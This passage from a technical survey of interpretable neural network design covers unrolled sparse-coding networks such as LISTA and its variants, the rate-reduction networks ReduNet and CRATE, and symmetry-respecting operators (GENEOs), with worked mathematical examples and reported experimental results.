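Suppose training produces a single layer that computes $S_{0.1}(0.9y)$, which equals $0.9y-0.1$ for the inputs below. At $y=1$ it outputs 0.8, the Lasso solution, so one layer replaces many ISTA steps. At $y=2$ it outputs 1.7, but the solution is 1.8. At $y=0.15$ it outputs 0.035, but the solution is 0, so the layer keeps a faint note that the Lasso would remove.

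One can still read this layer as a step of ISTA. Starting from $x=0$, a step gives $S_{\lambda t}(ty)$, which matches the trained layer if $t=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.1/0.9\approx0.11$. With those settings, further steps of ISTA would converge to about 0.89 when $y=1$. The trained layer is therefore the first step towards the solution of a different problem, and its output happens to equal the right answer for the original one.

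Any layer $S_\theta(wy)$ with positive $w$ and $\theta$ can be read this way, by setting $t=w$ and $\lambda=\theta/w$, so the reading is not evidence that training found good values. Every pair with $w-\theta=0.8$ fits the example $y=1$ perfectly. Adding $y=2$ to the training set would leave only $w=1$ and $\theta=0.2$, which solve the original problem in one step for every $y$. In this case, whether training finds the intended values depends on how varied the training data are.

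### How much faster the trained networks are

The reported gains are large but depend on the comparison. A version of Gregor and LeCun's method that unrolls coordinate descent instead of ISTA needed a tenth of the computation of ordinary coordinate descent to reach the same error. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) reports that LISTA reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than an accelerated form of ISTA. The advantage was smaller against AMP, a faster conventional algorithm. In a test in *Onsager-corrected deep learning for sparse linear inverse problems* (2016), LISTA took 16 layers to reduce the squared error to about 0.03% of the signal's energy, while AMP took 25 iterations.

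Unrolling has also improved results on practical tasks. Monga and colleagues describe ADMM-CSNet, an MRI network that unrolls the ADMM algorithm. It matched the accuracy of conventional methods with 10% less data and reconstructed images about 40 times faster.

Part of this speed comes from specialisation. Training fits LISTA's weights to one dictionary, and *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Deep Unfolding Network for Block-Sparse Signal Recovery* reports that the trained network fails on signals from a different one. To use ISTA with a new dictionary, by contrast, an engineer only has to replace $A$ in the formula.

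### Free matrices and untied layers

LISTA has much more freedom than the scalar example suggests. In ISTA both matrices come from $A$, so $I-W_2=tA^\top A$. This matrix is symmetric, and if $y$ has 250 entries and $x$ has 500, its rank is at most 250. LISTA can learn any 500 by 500 matrix as $W_2$, and almost none of them gives $I-W_2$ these properties, so in most cases the layer is not an exact ISTA step for any dictionary and step size.

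This can happen even with single numbers. If $W_1=ta$ and $W_2=1-ta^2$, then

$$t=\frac{W_1^2}{1-W_2}.$$

A layer with $W_1=0.5$ and $W_2=1.2$ would need a step size of $-1.25$, which means moving in the direction that increases the error.

The layers can also be *untied*, with each having its own weights. If the first layer matches $\lambda=0.3$ and the second matches $\lambda=0.1$, they are steps towards solving two different problems. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) states that trained unrolled networks no longer explicitly solve the optimisation problem behind them. The review *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) describes the interpretability of such networks as "structural here rather than global". People can recognise the form of each layer, but the layers together need not minimise any single objective.

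Some of these departures have a good explanation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, point out that ISTA with a large $\lambda$ converges quickly to an inaccurate estimate of the true signal, while ISTA with a small $\lambda$ converges slowly to a better one. A network with a different threshold in each layer can start with a large threshold and finish with a small one, a schedule that an engineer might also choose by hand.

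### What convergence requires of the weights

Chen and colleagues also asked which weights could work in a very deep network. Suppose there is no noise, so that $y=Ax^*$ for a true signal $x^*$ with few nonzero entries. If the network's output approaches $x^*$ for every such signal of limited size, and the matrices $W_2$ stay bounded, then the weights must satisfy

$$W_2-(I-W_1A)\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta\to0$$

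as the layers get deeper.

In outline, the reason is that a layer given the right answer must return it unchanged. Suppose $x^*$ has a single nonzero entry $c>0$. The next layer multiplies this entry by some number $m$ and subtracts the threshold $\theta$, giving $mc-\theta$. This equals $c$ for every $c>0$ only if $m=1$ and $\theta=0$. Without a threshold, the layer computes $W_1Ax^*+W_2x^*$, which equals $x^*$ for every sparse signal only if $W_2=I-W_1A$.

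Researchers call this relation *weight coupling*. Building it into every layer gives

$$x_{k+1}=S_{\theta_k}\bigl(x_k+W_k^\top(y-Ax_k)\bigr),$$

which restores much of the original reading. The layer again computes the unexplained remainder $y-Ax_k$ and uses it to correct the estimate. The difference from ISTA is that a learned matrix $W_k^\top$, instead of $A^\top$, turns the remainder into a correction.

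Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated signals with 500 entries, about 10% of them nonzero, each recovered from 250 measurements. In an ordinary 16-layer LISTA network, the weights moved towards the coupled form in the deeper layers even though nothing constrained them to, and the thresholds approached zero. A network with coupling built in reached the same final accuracy with about a third as many parameters.

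They also proved that good coupled weights exist if the signals are sparse enough. The error after $k$ layers is then at most

$$sB\,e^{-ck}+C\sigma,$$

where $s$ is the largest number of nonzero entries, $B$ the largest size of an entry, $\sigma$ the noise level, and $c$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on $A$ and $s$. If $e^{-c}$ were 0.5, for example, ten layers would reduce the first term about a thousandfold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such weights, as Shlezinger and colleagues stress. In Chen and colleagues' noise-free experiments, the error of the trained network did fall exponentially.

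Checking the coupling means comparing the learned $W_2$ with $I-W_1A$, which requires knowing $A$. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) notes that LISTA can be used when $A$ is unknown. This is convenient in practice, but it makes the check impossible.

### The training target changes the algorithm

Ablin and colleagues proved a similar theorem for networks that aim at the Lasso solution instead of the true signal. They trained coupled networks to make $F$ itself as small as possible, which requires no target codes. Write a layer as

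$$x\leftarrow S_{\beta\lambda}\bigl(x+\alpha W^\top(y-Ax)\bigr).$$

At a Lasso solution, every positive entry $x_j$ satisfies $A_j^\top(y-Ax)=\lambda$, where $A_j$ is the $j$th column of the dictionary. The layer leaves that entry unchanged only if $\alpha W_j^\top(y-Ax)=\beta\lambda$. Both equations can hold for all inputs only if $\alpha W=\beta A$, and the layer is then an ISTA step with step size $\beta$. So if a network's weights converge with depth, and its output converges to the Lasso solution for all suitably scaled inputs, its deep layers must approach ISTA steps. Ablin and colleagues observed this in the last layers of a 40-layer network.

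The theorem covers only deep layers. LISTA networks usually have 10 to 20 layers in practice, and neither theorem determines what the first few must do.

The two theorems also lead to different thresholds. A network trained to recover the true signal needs thresholds that vanish, whereas the thresholds of one trained on the Lasso must continue to depend on $\lambda$. In the scalar example without noise, the true signal is 1 and the Lasso solution is 0.8. The same architecture can therefore approximate two different procedures, depending on its training objective.

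ALISTA is a smaller relative of LISTA that trains only a step size and a threshold in each layer. It computes one matrix $W$ from the dictionary $A$ in advance, choosing it so that different dictionary entries interfere as little as possible. Shlezinger and colleagues report that ALISTA converges quickly to the true signal under reasonable conditions. But when Ablin and colleagues trained it on the Lasso objective, it failed to converge, as their theorem predicts, because $W$ is not a multiple of $A$.

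Step-LISTA keeps ISTA's matrices and trains only the step sizes. The table shows how many parameters each design would train in a 16-layer network of the size Chen and colleagues tested.

| Network | What training sets in each layer | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA | Two matrices and a threshold | 6,000,016 |
| LISTA with coupled weights | One matrix and a threshold | 2,000,016 |
| ALISTA | A step size and a threshold | 32 |
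| Step-LISTA | A step size | 16 |

In Step-LISTA, even the learned step sizes can be explained. ISTA's usual step size, $1/L$, is safe for any estimate. If an estimate has only a few nonzero entries and the next estimate adds no new ones, only the corresponding columns of $A$ matter, so a larger step is safe. Ablin and colleagues calculated these larger steps for the estimates in a 20-layer network and found that the learned steps grew along with them.

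This restriction helped on some problems and hurt on others. With 64 measurements and 256 unknowns, Step-LISTA did best at $\lambda=0.8$, where solutions were very sparse. At $\lambda=0.1$ the solutions had more nonzero entries, so large steps were not safe, and LISTA did best.

### A parameter outside its range

A parameter's trained value can contradict the clear meaning that the design gave it. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Sequential Sparse Recovery* (Wisdom, Powers and colleagues, 2016) unrolled a version of ISTA for sequences and described the weights as "perfectly interpretable". Each image was treated as a sequence of 128 columns, and the network reconstructed every column from 32 measurements. The objective had one penalty, $\lambda_1$, for using many wavelets and another, $\lambda_2$, for columns that differ from a prediction based on the previous column.

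Training raised $\lambda_1$ from 0.5 to 3.07, which suggests that sparsity became more important, and changed $\lambda_2$ from 1 to $-0.04$. In the statistical model behind the network, $\lambda_2$ is proportional to the noise variance times the precision of the prediction, neither of which can be negative. Taken literally, the negative value means that the trained network slightly rewards columns for being unpredictable.

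Wisdom and colleagues acknowledged that $\lambda_2$ had lost its interpretation and suggested forcing it to stay nonnegative. The network was still more accurate than two conventional recurrent networks and trained faster, so good performance did not show that the parameters had kept their meaning. But the known structure made the problem visible, because nobody would have had a reason to question a weight of $-0.04$ in an ordinary network.

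### Black boxes inside an unrolled network

Some designs replace part of the algorithm with an ordinary neural network. Monga and colleagues describe a method by Adler and colleagues for reconstructing low-dose CT scans. It unrolls an algorithm that uses proximal operators and replaces those operators with trained ones, such as small convolutional networks. This improved the images, but a convolutional network is not necessarily the proximal operator of any function.

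A proximal operator on single numbers can never decrease as its input increases. To see why, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be its outputs for $v_1$ and $v_2$. Each output is at least as good as the other for its own input, and adding the two inequalities gives

$$(z_1-z_2)(v_1-v_2)\ge0.$$

A trained module that turned 1 into 0.8 and 2 into 0.5 would violate this condition, so it would not enforce any penalty $\phi$. It would still be labelled "proximal step" in the diagram, but the label would describe only the step it replaced.

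Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish four kinds of unfolding by what training is allowed to change.

| What training changes | Example | What people can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes and other settings of the algorithm | Aiming radio beams | Every operation |
| The objective as well | LISTA | The form of each layer |
| A correction added to each step | Allocating power among radio transmitters | The original step, but not how the network computes the correction |
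| The step itself | DeepSIC, which separates overlapping radio signals | What passes between layers, but not how each layer computes it |

The second kind covers a wide range of objectives, including sparse rate reduction, which leads to layers like those of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. LISTA fits here only loosely, since its free matrices may not correspond to any objective of the Lasso form.

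In DeepSIC, each layer takes estimated probabilities for the symbols that the users sent and improves them. An engineer can inspect these probabilities after every layer, but small neural networks produce them. We know what each network is meant to compute but not how it does so, as with $N_1$ and $N_2$ in the predator and prey model.

Shlezinger and colleagues compared all four kinds on one simulated task, splitting a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix into a simple part (of rank 5) and a sparse part. The original algorithm, with settings tuned by hand, needed more than 100,000 iterations to converge, while each unrolled network had 10 layers. The network with learned settings had only 30 trainable numbers, compared with about 3 million for the one with learned corrections and about 10 million for the one with neural steps.

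All four networks were about equally accurate when they received a correct description of the problem. When the description contained errors, the network that could learn a new objective did clearly better than the others, including the much larger one with neural steps. The most opaque design had no advantage in accuracy in either condition, though this is a single simulation.

### What a known structure still provides

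Monga and colleagues argue that an unrolled network is naturally interpretable as an algorithm with optimised parameters. This claim fits Step-LISTA well but is too strong for networks with free matrices or neural modules. Their argument about data applies more widely. The structure already contains knowledge about the problem, so the network usually has fewer parameters and can learn from fewer examples. This matters in medical imaging, where data are expensive to collect.

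There is some theory to support this. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a result by Schnoor and colleagues for a family of ISTA-like networks with fixed thresholds. With high probability, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{P\log K}{N}},$$

where $P$ is the number of trained parameters, $K$ the number of layers and $N$ the number of examples. Using the same matrices in all 16 layers instead of separate ones divides $P$ by 16, so the same bound holds with a sixteenth of the examples. These are upper limits, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

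The algorithm's structure also helps in training. Each layer's output is an estimate of the final answer, so engineers can train the first layer to be as accurate as possible, then the second, and so on. In the matrix-splitting task, Shlezinger and colleagues got the best results by training the layers in turn and then all together, rather than all together from the start. An ordinary network can't be trained this way because nobody knows what its inner layers should output.

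If only the step sizes are trainable, the network can also work on problems of a different size. Shlezinger and colleagues report that the network for aiming radio beams often works with a different number of antennas without retraining. Unrolled networks also seem to cope better than ordinary ones with some changes in the data. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* gives the example of imaging a different type of structure within cells. This is consistent with LISTA's failure with a new dictionary, because a different cell structure changes which signals are common but can leave the relation between signal and measurement the same.

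Engineers can obtain guarantees by adding checks around the learned steps. Ablin and colleagues illustrate this with a version of ISTA that takes a larger step only if a test shows it is safe, and otherwise takes the ordinary step, so no iteration increases $F$. Shlezinger and colleagues cite similar safeguards by Heaton and colleagues that ensure convergence for a broad class of unrolled networks, whatever their layers contain.

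People can also check the final answer without interpreting any weights. At a Lasso solution, the match between each dictionary column and the remainder, $A_j^\top(y-Ax)$, must equal $\lambda$ for positive entries and $-\lambda$ for negative ones, and lie between the two for zero entries. In the scalar example with $y=2$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the trained layer outputs 1.7 and leaves a remainder of 0.3, so an engineer could tell that the output is wrong without knowing that the right answer is 1.8. Image classifiers have no comparable test, because no equation determines whether a photograph shows a gull. The test requires a known dictionary and suits only networks meant to solve the Lasso, so a network that recovered the true signal perfectly would fail it.

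## Layers derived from an objective or a symmetry

Unrolling requires a problem that engineers can already state mathematically, and image classification usually isn't one. For such tasks, designers who want transparent operators have started from an objective or a symmetry instead. Some write a formula that scores how good a set of features is, and build each layer as a step that improves the score. Others decide which changes to the input, such as rotating a molecule, should carry over to the output, and allow only operations that preserve this relationship.

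### Rate reduction

Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, propose that good features take up a lot of room as a whole but little room within each class. They measure room by the number of bits it takes to record the features to within a precision $\varepsilon$. Suppose there are $m$ images with $n$ features each, and the columns of a matrix $Z$ hold these features. The average number of bits per image, called the *coding rate*, is approximately

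$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det(I+\alpha ZZ^\top),\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The matrix $ZZ^\top$ describes how far the features extend in each direction. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the formula becomes $\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1+\alpha\lambda_i)$. Each term is positive unless the features have no component in that direction, in which case $\lambda_i=0$ and the term is $\log_2 1=0$.

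The second quantity applies the same formula to each class separately and takes a weighted average:

$$R_c(Z)=\sum_j\frac{m_j}{2m}\log_2\det(I+\alpha_jZ_jZ_j^\top),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{n}{m_j\varepsilon^2},$$

where $Z_j$ holds the features of the $m_j$ images in class $j$. The *rate reduction* is the difference,

$$\Delta R=R(Z)-R_c(Z).$$

Enlarging all the features would raise $\Delta R$ without improving them, so Chan and colleagues fix the features' size, for instance by scaling each image's feature vector to length 1.

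An example with four images shows what the objective rewards. It has two classes with two images each, four features per image, and $\alpha=3.5$.

| Arrangement of the four feature vectors | $R$ | $R_c$ | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Identical within a class, at right angles between classes | 3.00 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| All at right angles | 4.34 | 3.00 | 1.34 |

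The first arrangement is useless for classification and scores zero. The second separates the classes perfectly, but the third scores higher because the images in each class also differ from one another. Chan and colleagues want this variety. Networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, tend to shrink each class to a single point, which discards everything about an image except its label.

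They prove that the best features have this general shape, given a limit on how many dimensions each class may use. If the feature space is large enough, the classes occupy *subspaces* (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents) at right angles to each other. If $\varepsilon$ is also small enough, each class uses all the dimensions its limit allows.

An ordinary network can also be trained on this objective. Chan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to maximise $\Delta R$ on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and it reached 94.0% accuracy, against 93.9% with cross-entropy. With half of the training labels corrupted, accuracy was 84.3% with $\Delta R$ and 60.3% with cross-entropy. They point out that training on $\Delta R$ makes the features easier to interpret but leaves the network as opaque as before, since nothing explains why its layers raise $\Delta R$.

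### A layer without backpropagation

ReduNet is their answer to that problem. It starts with the data as the first set of features and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises $\Delta R$ fastest. That direction is

$$EZ-\sum_j\gamma_jC_jZ\Pi_j,$$

where $\Pi_j$ selects the images of class $j$, $\gamma_j=m_j/m$ is that class's share of the data, and

$$E=\alpha(I+\alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1},\qquad C_j=\alpha_j(I+\alpha_jZ_jZ_j^\top)^{-1}.$$

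$E$ comes from the first term of the objective and spreads all the features out. $C_j$ comes from the second term and pulls the features of class $j$ together.

A new image has no label, so the network doesn't know which $C_j$ to apply. ReduNet estimates the probability $\pi_j(z)$ that features $z$ belong to class $j$ from the size of $C_jz$, which is small when $z$ lies in that class's subspace. One layer then computes

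$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\Bigl(Ez-\sum_j\gamma_j\,\pi_j(z)\,C_jz\Bigr)$$

and rescales the result to length 1. The step size is $\eta$. The estimate of $\pi_j$ supplies the layer's nonlinearity, and it also means that the step on a new image only approximates the true gradient.

In the second arrangement in the table, class 1 is at $(1,0,0,0)$ and class 2 is at $(0,1,0,0)$. $E$ multiplies the two coordinates in use by about 0.44 and the two unused ones by 3.5, so it pushes features mainly towards the unused directions. $C_1$ multiplies the first coordinate by about 0.47 and the other three by 7. The layer subtracts $C_1z$, so it mostly removes components outside class 1's direction.

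Suppose a new image has features $(0.8,0.6,0,0)$. The lengths of $C_1z$ and $C_2z$ are 4.22 and 5.61. Applying a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, to the negatives of these lengths gives class 1 a probability of 0.80. With $\eta=0.1$, the layer moves the features to $(0.76,0.46,0,0)$, and rescaling gives $(0.86,0.51,0,0)$, which is closer to class 1 than the original features were.

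All the weights in this calculation come from a formula applied to the four training images. The next layer's weights come from passing those images through this layer and applying the formula again. Unlike LISTA and its relatives, ReduNet does this without *backpropagation*, the usual method of calculating how each weight affects the final error so that training can adjust it.

The same construction can produce convolutions. To make a classifier ignore shifts, Chan and colleagues put every shifted copy of an image into the same class as the original. They prove that $E$ and $C_j$ then act as convolutions, so designers don't have to choose a convolutional network in advance. The network does need an additional stage at the start, because shifted copies of different classes are hard to separate unless the signals are sparse in some set of filters. In the experiments on digits, the filters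 in that stage were random, so their individual weights have no meaning even though the stage has a clear purpose.

### How well the construction works

Chan and colleagues tested the network on 100 images of handwritten digits. The rate reduction rose from layer to layer, as intended. The network also mapped images of different digits to nearly perpendicular subspaces, including images that had been rotated or shifted.

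Accuracy was less impressive. A 30-layer ReduNet built from 500 digits classified 89.8% of new digits correctly. Bruna and Mallat's scattering classifier did better with only 300, although ReduNet's task was harder because its classifications had to stay the same under all cyclic shifts. Chan and colleagues then added a final layer and trained the whole network by backpropagation on the full training set, raising accuracy to 97.8%. The same architecture reached 93.2% when trained from random weights, so the constructed weights were a better starting point.

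This improvement weakens the explanation because backpropagation changes $E$ to reduce the classification error. $E$ starts as exactly the matrix that spreads out the training features, but after backpropagation someone would have to compare it with the formula to find out whether it still spreads them out.

The construction also explains the operators better than the features. Anyone can verify that a layer moves images of sevens towards a certain subspace, but the directions in that subspace are unlabelled. To interpret the directions in their ResNet-18, Chan and colleagues picked out the ten bird or ship photographs that best matched each one. People use the same post-hoc inspection for unlabelled features in any other network.

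Chan and colleagues expect the basic ReduNet to work when each class is already close to a subspace, but they note that real photographs are much more complicated. The network can also need hundreds of layers because simple gradient steps converge slowly.

### From compression to attention

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, changed the objective to get a network that works on larger tasks. Their design, CRATE (Coding-RATE transformer), cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a *token*. The columns of $Z$ are now the tokens of one image, and the objective is to maximise

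$$R(Z)-R^c(Z\mid U_1,\dots,U_K)-\lambda\|Z\|_1.$$

The matrices $U_1,\dots,U_K$ describe $K$ subspaces, which are learned in training and replace the labelled classes. $R^c$ is the sum of the tokens' coding rates after projection onto each subspace. The last term favours tokens with few nonzero entries. The first two terms cannot do this, because rotating all the tokens and subspaces together leaves both coding rates unchanged, however many nonzero entries the rotation creates.

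Each CRATE layer has two steps. The first should lower $R^c$, and the second should make the tokens sparser without lowering $R$.

The exact gradient for the first step is

$$\nabla R^c=\beta\sum_kU_kU_k^\top Z\bigl(I+\beta(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\bigr)^{-1},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the precision (using natural logarithms). The inverse is expensive to compute for every subspace in every layer, so Yu and colleagues replace $(I+M)^{-1}$ with $I-M$. The matrix $M$ contains the similarity of every token to every other, and they next pass these similarities through a softmax. The result is

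$$\operatorname{SSA}_k(Z)=U_k^\top Z\,\operatorname{softmax}\bigl((U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\bigr),$$

which projects the tokens onto subspace $k$ and replaces each one with a weighted average that favours similar tokens. This is very close to the attention step of an ordinary transformer. The main difference is that an ordinary transformer learns three separate matrices for comparing and averaging the tokens, while CRATE uses $U_k$ for all three.

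Two more changes lead to the layer that Yu and colleagues train. They give the tokens from the previous layer a weight of 1 where the derivation gives a smaller one. They also replace the matrix that combines the $K$ results, which the derivation had fixed as $\beta[U_1,\dots,U_K]$, with a freely trained matrix $W$, because this speeds up training considerably. The layer becomes

$$Z\leftarrow Z+W\begin{bmatrix}\operatorname{SSA}_1(Z)\\\vdots\\\operatorname{SSA}_K(Z)\end{bmatrix}.$$

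### What the approximations change

For example, for a single token consisting of one number $z$, with $\beta=1$, the exact gradient is $z/(1+z^2)$, and the first approximation gives $z(1-z^2)$. At $z=0.5$ the two are close, 0.4 and 0.375. At $z=2$ the exact gradient is again 0.4, but the approximation gives $-6$. A descent step would then make $z$ larger, which raises the coding rate instead of lowering it. The approximation is good only when the tokens are small relative to the precision.

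The softmax removes this problem but introduces another. A single token is compared only with itself, so its softmax weight is always 1 and the layer computes $z\leftarrow z+wz$, where $w$ is the trained matrix $W$ reduced to a single number. If $w=-0.5$, the token shrinks from 2 to 1 and its coding rate falls from 1.16 bits to 0.5, whereas $w=0.5$ makes it grow to 3 and raises the rate to 1.66 bits. The matrix from the derivation would give $w=\beta$, which is positive, so the token would grow.

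A single token is an extreme case, since attention is meant to compare tokens with each other, but it shows that the layer's form doesn't guarantee compression. Whether a trained layer compresses its input depends on $W$, which the derivation no longer determines.

Yu and colleagues also justify the attention step as a way to remove noise. Suppose a token lies in one of several subspaces and is observed with a little noise. The best estimate of the original token is roughly a weighted sum of the noisy token's projections onto the subspaces, where a softmax gives the most weight to the subspace that fits best. For example, if the subspaces are the two axes of a plane and the noise has variance 0.1, the noisy token $(0.9,0.3)$ becomes about $(0.88,0.01)$. The formula keeps nearly all of the component along the first axis and removes nearly all of the other.

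They describe this operation as quite similar to CRATE's attention applied to one token. The resemblance is loose, because the softmax in the noise formula weights subspaces, while the one in CRATE weights tokens. A single token always gets a weight of 1 in CRATE. With the derived matrix, CRATE's attention would return a multiple of $(0.9,0.3)$, leaving the token's direction unchanged.

### The sparsifying step

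For the second step, Yu and colleagues apply sparse coding to the tokens, using a square dictionary $D$. One step of ISTA, with the soft threshold restricted to nonnegative values, gives

$$Z\leftarrow\operatorname{ReLU}\bigl(Z+\eta D^\top(Z-DZ)-\eta\lambda\bigr).$$

In an ordinary transformer, a small two-layer network sits in this position.

Under the objective, this step should also keep $R(Z)$ high, but $R$ doesn't appear in the formula. Yu and colleagues leave it out by assuming that the columns of $D$ are nearly perpendicular. Multiplying by $D$ is then almost a rotation, and rotations don't change the coding rate. If training produced a dictionary with many similar columns, this argument would fail, and the step could make the tokens sparse while reducing the variety that the $R$ term is meant to preserve.

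### Image classification with CRATE

ReduNet was unusual in setting its weights without backpropagation, but Yu and colleagues use backpropagation to train CRATE's $U_k$, $D$ and $W$. For image classification, they minimise cross-entropy on ImageNet. The sparse rate reduction determined the form of the layers, but it isn't the training objective.

The table compares CRATE with vision transformers (ViT) that Yu and colleagues also trained on the standard ImageNet data. The last two columns show accuracy after further training on smaller sets of photographs.

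| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Pets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.09 | 66.7 | 95.5 | 81.4 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.12 | 69.2 | 96.0 | 84.9 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.80 | 70.8 | 96.8 | 85.3 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.64 | 71.3 | 97.2 | 87.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.72 | 71.5 | 96.6 | 88.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.05 | 72.4 | 97.2 | 88.6 |

Yu and colleagues call these results similar, and at about 22 million parameters the gap on ImageNet is only 1.6 percentage points. CRATE compares less well at other sizes. The smallest ViT scored slightly higher on ImageNet than the largest CRATE, which has over 13 times as many parameters. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet helped CRATE a great deal, bringing CRATE-Base to 79.5%.

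The gap between CRATE and the ViT was wider when the networks were first trained to fill in missing patches and then adapted to classification. A CRATE model with 44.6 million parameters scored 78.5% on flowers and 76.7% on pets, against 84.2% and 81.7% for a ViT with 47.6 million.

These results are still much better than those of ReduNet, which Yu and colleagues say had only been tested on small datasets. They also stress that they chose the simplest version of every component and did not aim for the best possible scores. The results show that deriving the outline of a transformer from a stated objective can produce a useful classifier, but they can't show that the classifier works *because* its layers improve that objective.

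### Checking the trained layers

The objective allows a direct test, in which one feeds images to a trained network and calculates $R^c$ and the number of nonzero entries after each layer. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), a shorter CRATE paper by the same group, presents this test as one of its two main goals, since people usually evaluate black-box networks only on their final output. Yu and colleagues report that trained CRATE networks learn to compress and sparsify their features for both text and images.

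This is evidence that the layers retain some of their intended function after training, and few of the other designs have been tested for this. It is weaker evidence that they optimise the full objective, because compression and sparsity are only part of it. In the table of four images, the useless arrangement with identical features had an $R^c$ as low as any. A layer that multiplied every token by 0.5 would also lower both $R^c$ and $\|Z\|_1$, but it would lower $R$ too. A convincing test has to measure $R$, or the difference $R - R^c$, and keep the scale of the features fixed.

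The test also depends on which subspaces it uses. Every CRATE layer has its own $U_k$ and $D$, because Yu and colleagues assume that the token distribution changes from layer to layer. Each layer should therefore lower the coding rate relative to its own subspaces, so every step can succeed without the steps adding up to progress on a single objective. The same is true of untied layers in LISTA.

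A control is as important as the trend. If an ordinary transformer also compressed its tokens from layer to layer, the trend would be a general property of trained transformers, and CRATE's derivation would explain less of it. A CRATE network with random weights would be another useful comparison, because it differs from the trained network only in its weights.

### The claim of full interpretability

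Chan and colleagues call ReduNet a white box because all its components have a precise interpretation. This fairly describes the operators of the constructed network, apart from the random filters in front of it. Yu and colleagues likewise call CRATE "mathematically fully interpretable". However, their definition of "white-box" requires only that people understand the motivation and structure of each layer. CRATE largely meets that standard, which does not cover the values of the trained weights.

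In their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), several of whom designed CRATE, extend the claim to networks that nobody derived from an objective. They write that ResNets, convolutional networks and transformers "can all be mathematically interpreted as (unrolled) optimization algorithms" that compress data step by step. They add that the framework leads to simpler and more efficient designs, and they derive a version of CRATE for text.

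Such breadth helps a theory of architectures, because it would explain why designs people found by trial and error look alike, but it is a disadvantage when explaining a particular network. A reading that fits every transformer is generic in Zhang and colleagues' sense and applies equally to one with random weights.

The derivation isn't unique either. Yu and colleagues mention several competing interpretations of the attention layer, and note that one could replace any part of CRATE with another that plays the same conceptual role. The same operation can therefore be interpreted as a step towards different objectives. The layer's formula is compatible with all of them, so deciding between them requires measurements on trained networks.

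The most useful practical result may be the smaller number of matrices. CRATE-Base has less than 30% of the parameters of a ViT with the same dimensions, and each of its attention heads has a single matrix $U_k$ to analyse, where a ViT head has three. An analyst still has to find out what the subspace spanned by $U_k$ represents.

### Operators that respect a symmetry

ReduNet's convolutions came from a requirement about shifts. *Group equivariant non-expansive operators*, or GENEOs, make such requirements the whole basis of the design, without an objective for the features. *GENEOnet* (2025) defines them by two properties. A GENEO commutes with every transformation in a chosen *group*, a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations. It also never increases the distance between two inputs. In the simplest case, an operator $F$ has to satisfy

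$$F(g\varphi)=gF(\varphi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|F(\varphi_1)-F(\varphi_2)\|\le\|\varphi_1-\varphi_2\|$$

for every transformation $g$ in the group and all inputs $\varphi$, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. The first property is *equivariance*. It differs from invariance, in which the output would stay the same when the input moves.

A moving average over two samples of a cyclic signal has both properties:

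$$(Fx)[n]=\frac{x[n]+x[n+1]}2.$$

The average turns $(4,0,2,0)$ into $(2,1,1,2)$. Shifting the input one place to the right gives $(0,4,0,2)$, which averages to $(2,2,1,1)$, the first output shifted one place to the right. The same holds for any signal and any shift, because the formula is the same at every position.

For the second property, let the distance between two signals be the largest difference at any position. If $x$ and $y$ differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, then

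$$|(Fx)[n]-(Fy)[n]|\le\frac{|x[n]-y[n]|+|x[n+1]-y[n+1]|}2\le\delta.$$

Averaging can therefore bring signals closer together but can't drive them apart.

Doubling the output to $x[n]+x[n+1]$ keeps the operator equivariant, since the formula still treats all positions alike, but makes it expansive. The signals $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,0,0)$ are 1 apart, but the doubled operator maps them to $(2,2,2,2)$ and $(0,0,0,0)$, which are 2 apart. A chain of ten such operators could magnify a small disturbance by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, whereas a chain of ten GENEOs can't magnify it, and neither can a scattering network.

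### Why the space of operators matters

Training a network of this kind means searching for the best operator with the required properties, and non-expansiveness, the limit on distances, helps ensure that a best operator exists. For example, operators that multiply a signal by a fixed number $c$ all commute with shifts. If $c$ could be any number, a loss function that kept falling as $c$ grew would have no minimum. Non-expansiveness restricts $c$ to the range from $-1$ to $1$, inclusive, and every continuous loss function has a minimum there.

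The general version of this restriction is *compactness*. In a compact space, every infinite sequence of operators has a subsequence that approaches an operator in the space, so a search can't converge to something outside it. For any chosen accuracy, a finite collection of operators can also approximate all the others. The space of GENEOs is compact under suitable conditions, including compactness of the input and output spaces.

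*Convexity* means that a weighted average of two allowed operators is also allowed. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are GENEOs for the same group, $0\le a\le1$, and averages of outputs are valid outputs, then $aF_1+(1-a)F_2$ commutes with the transformations and, by the triangle inequality, doesn't increase distances. As *GENEOnet* notes, a strictly convex cost then has a single minimum, because the operator halfway between two different operators of equal cost has a lower cost than either.

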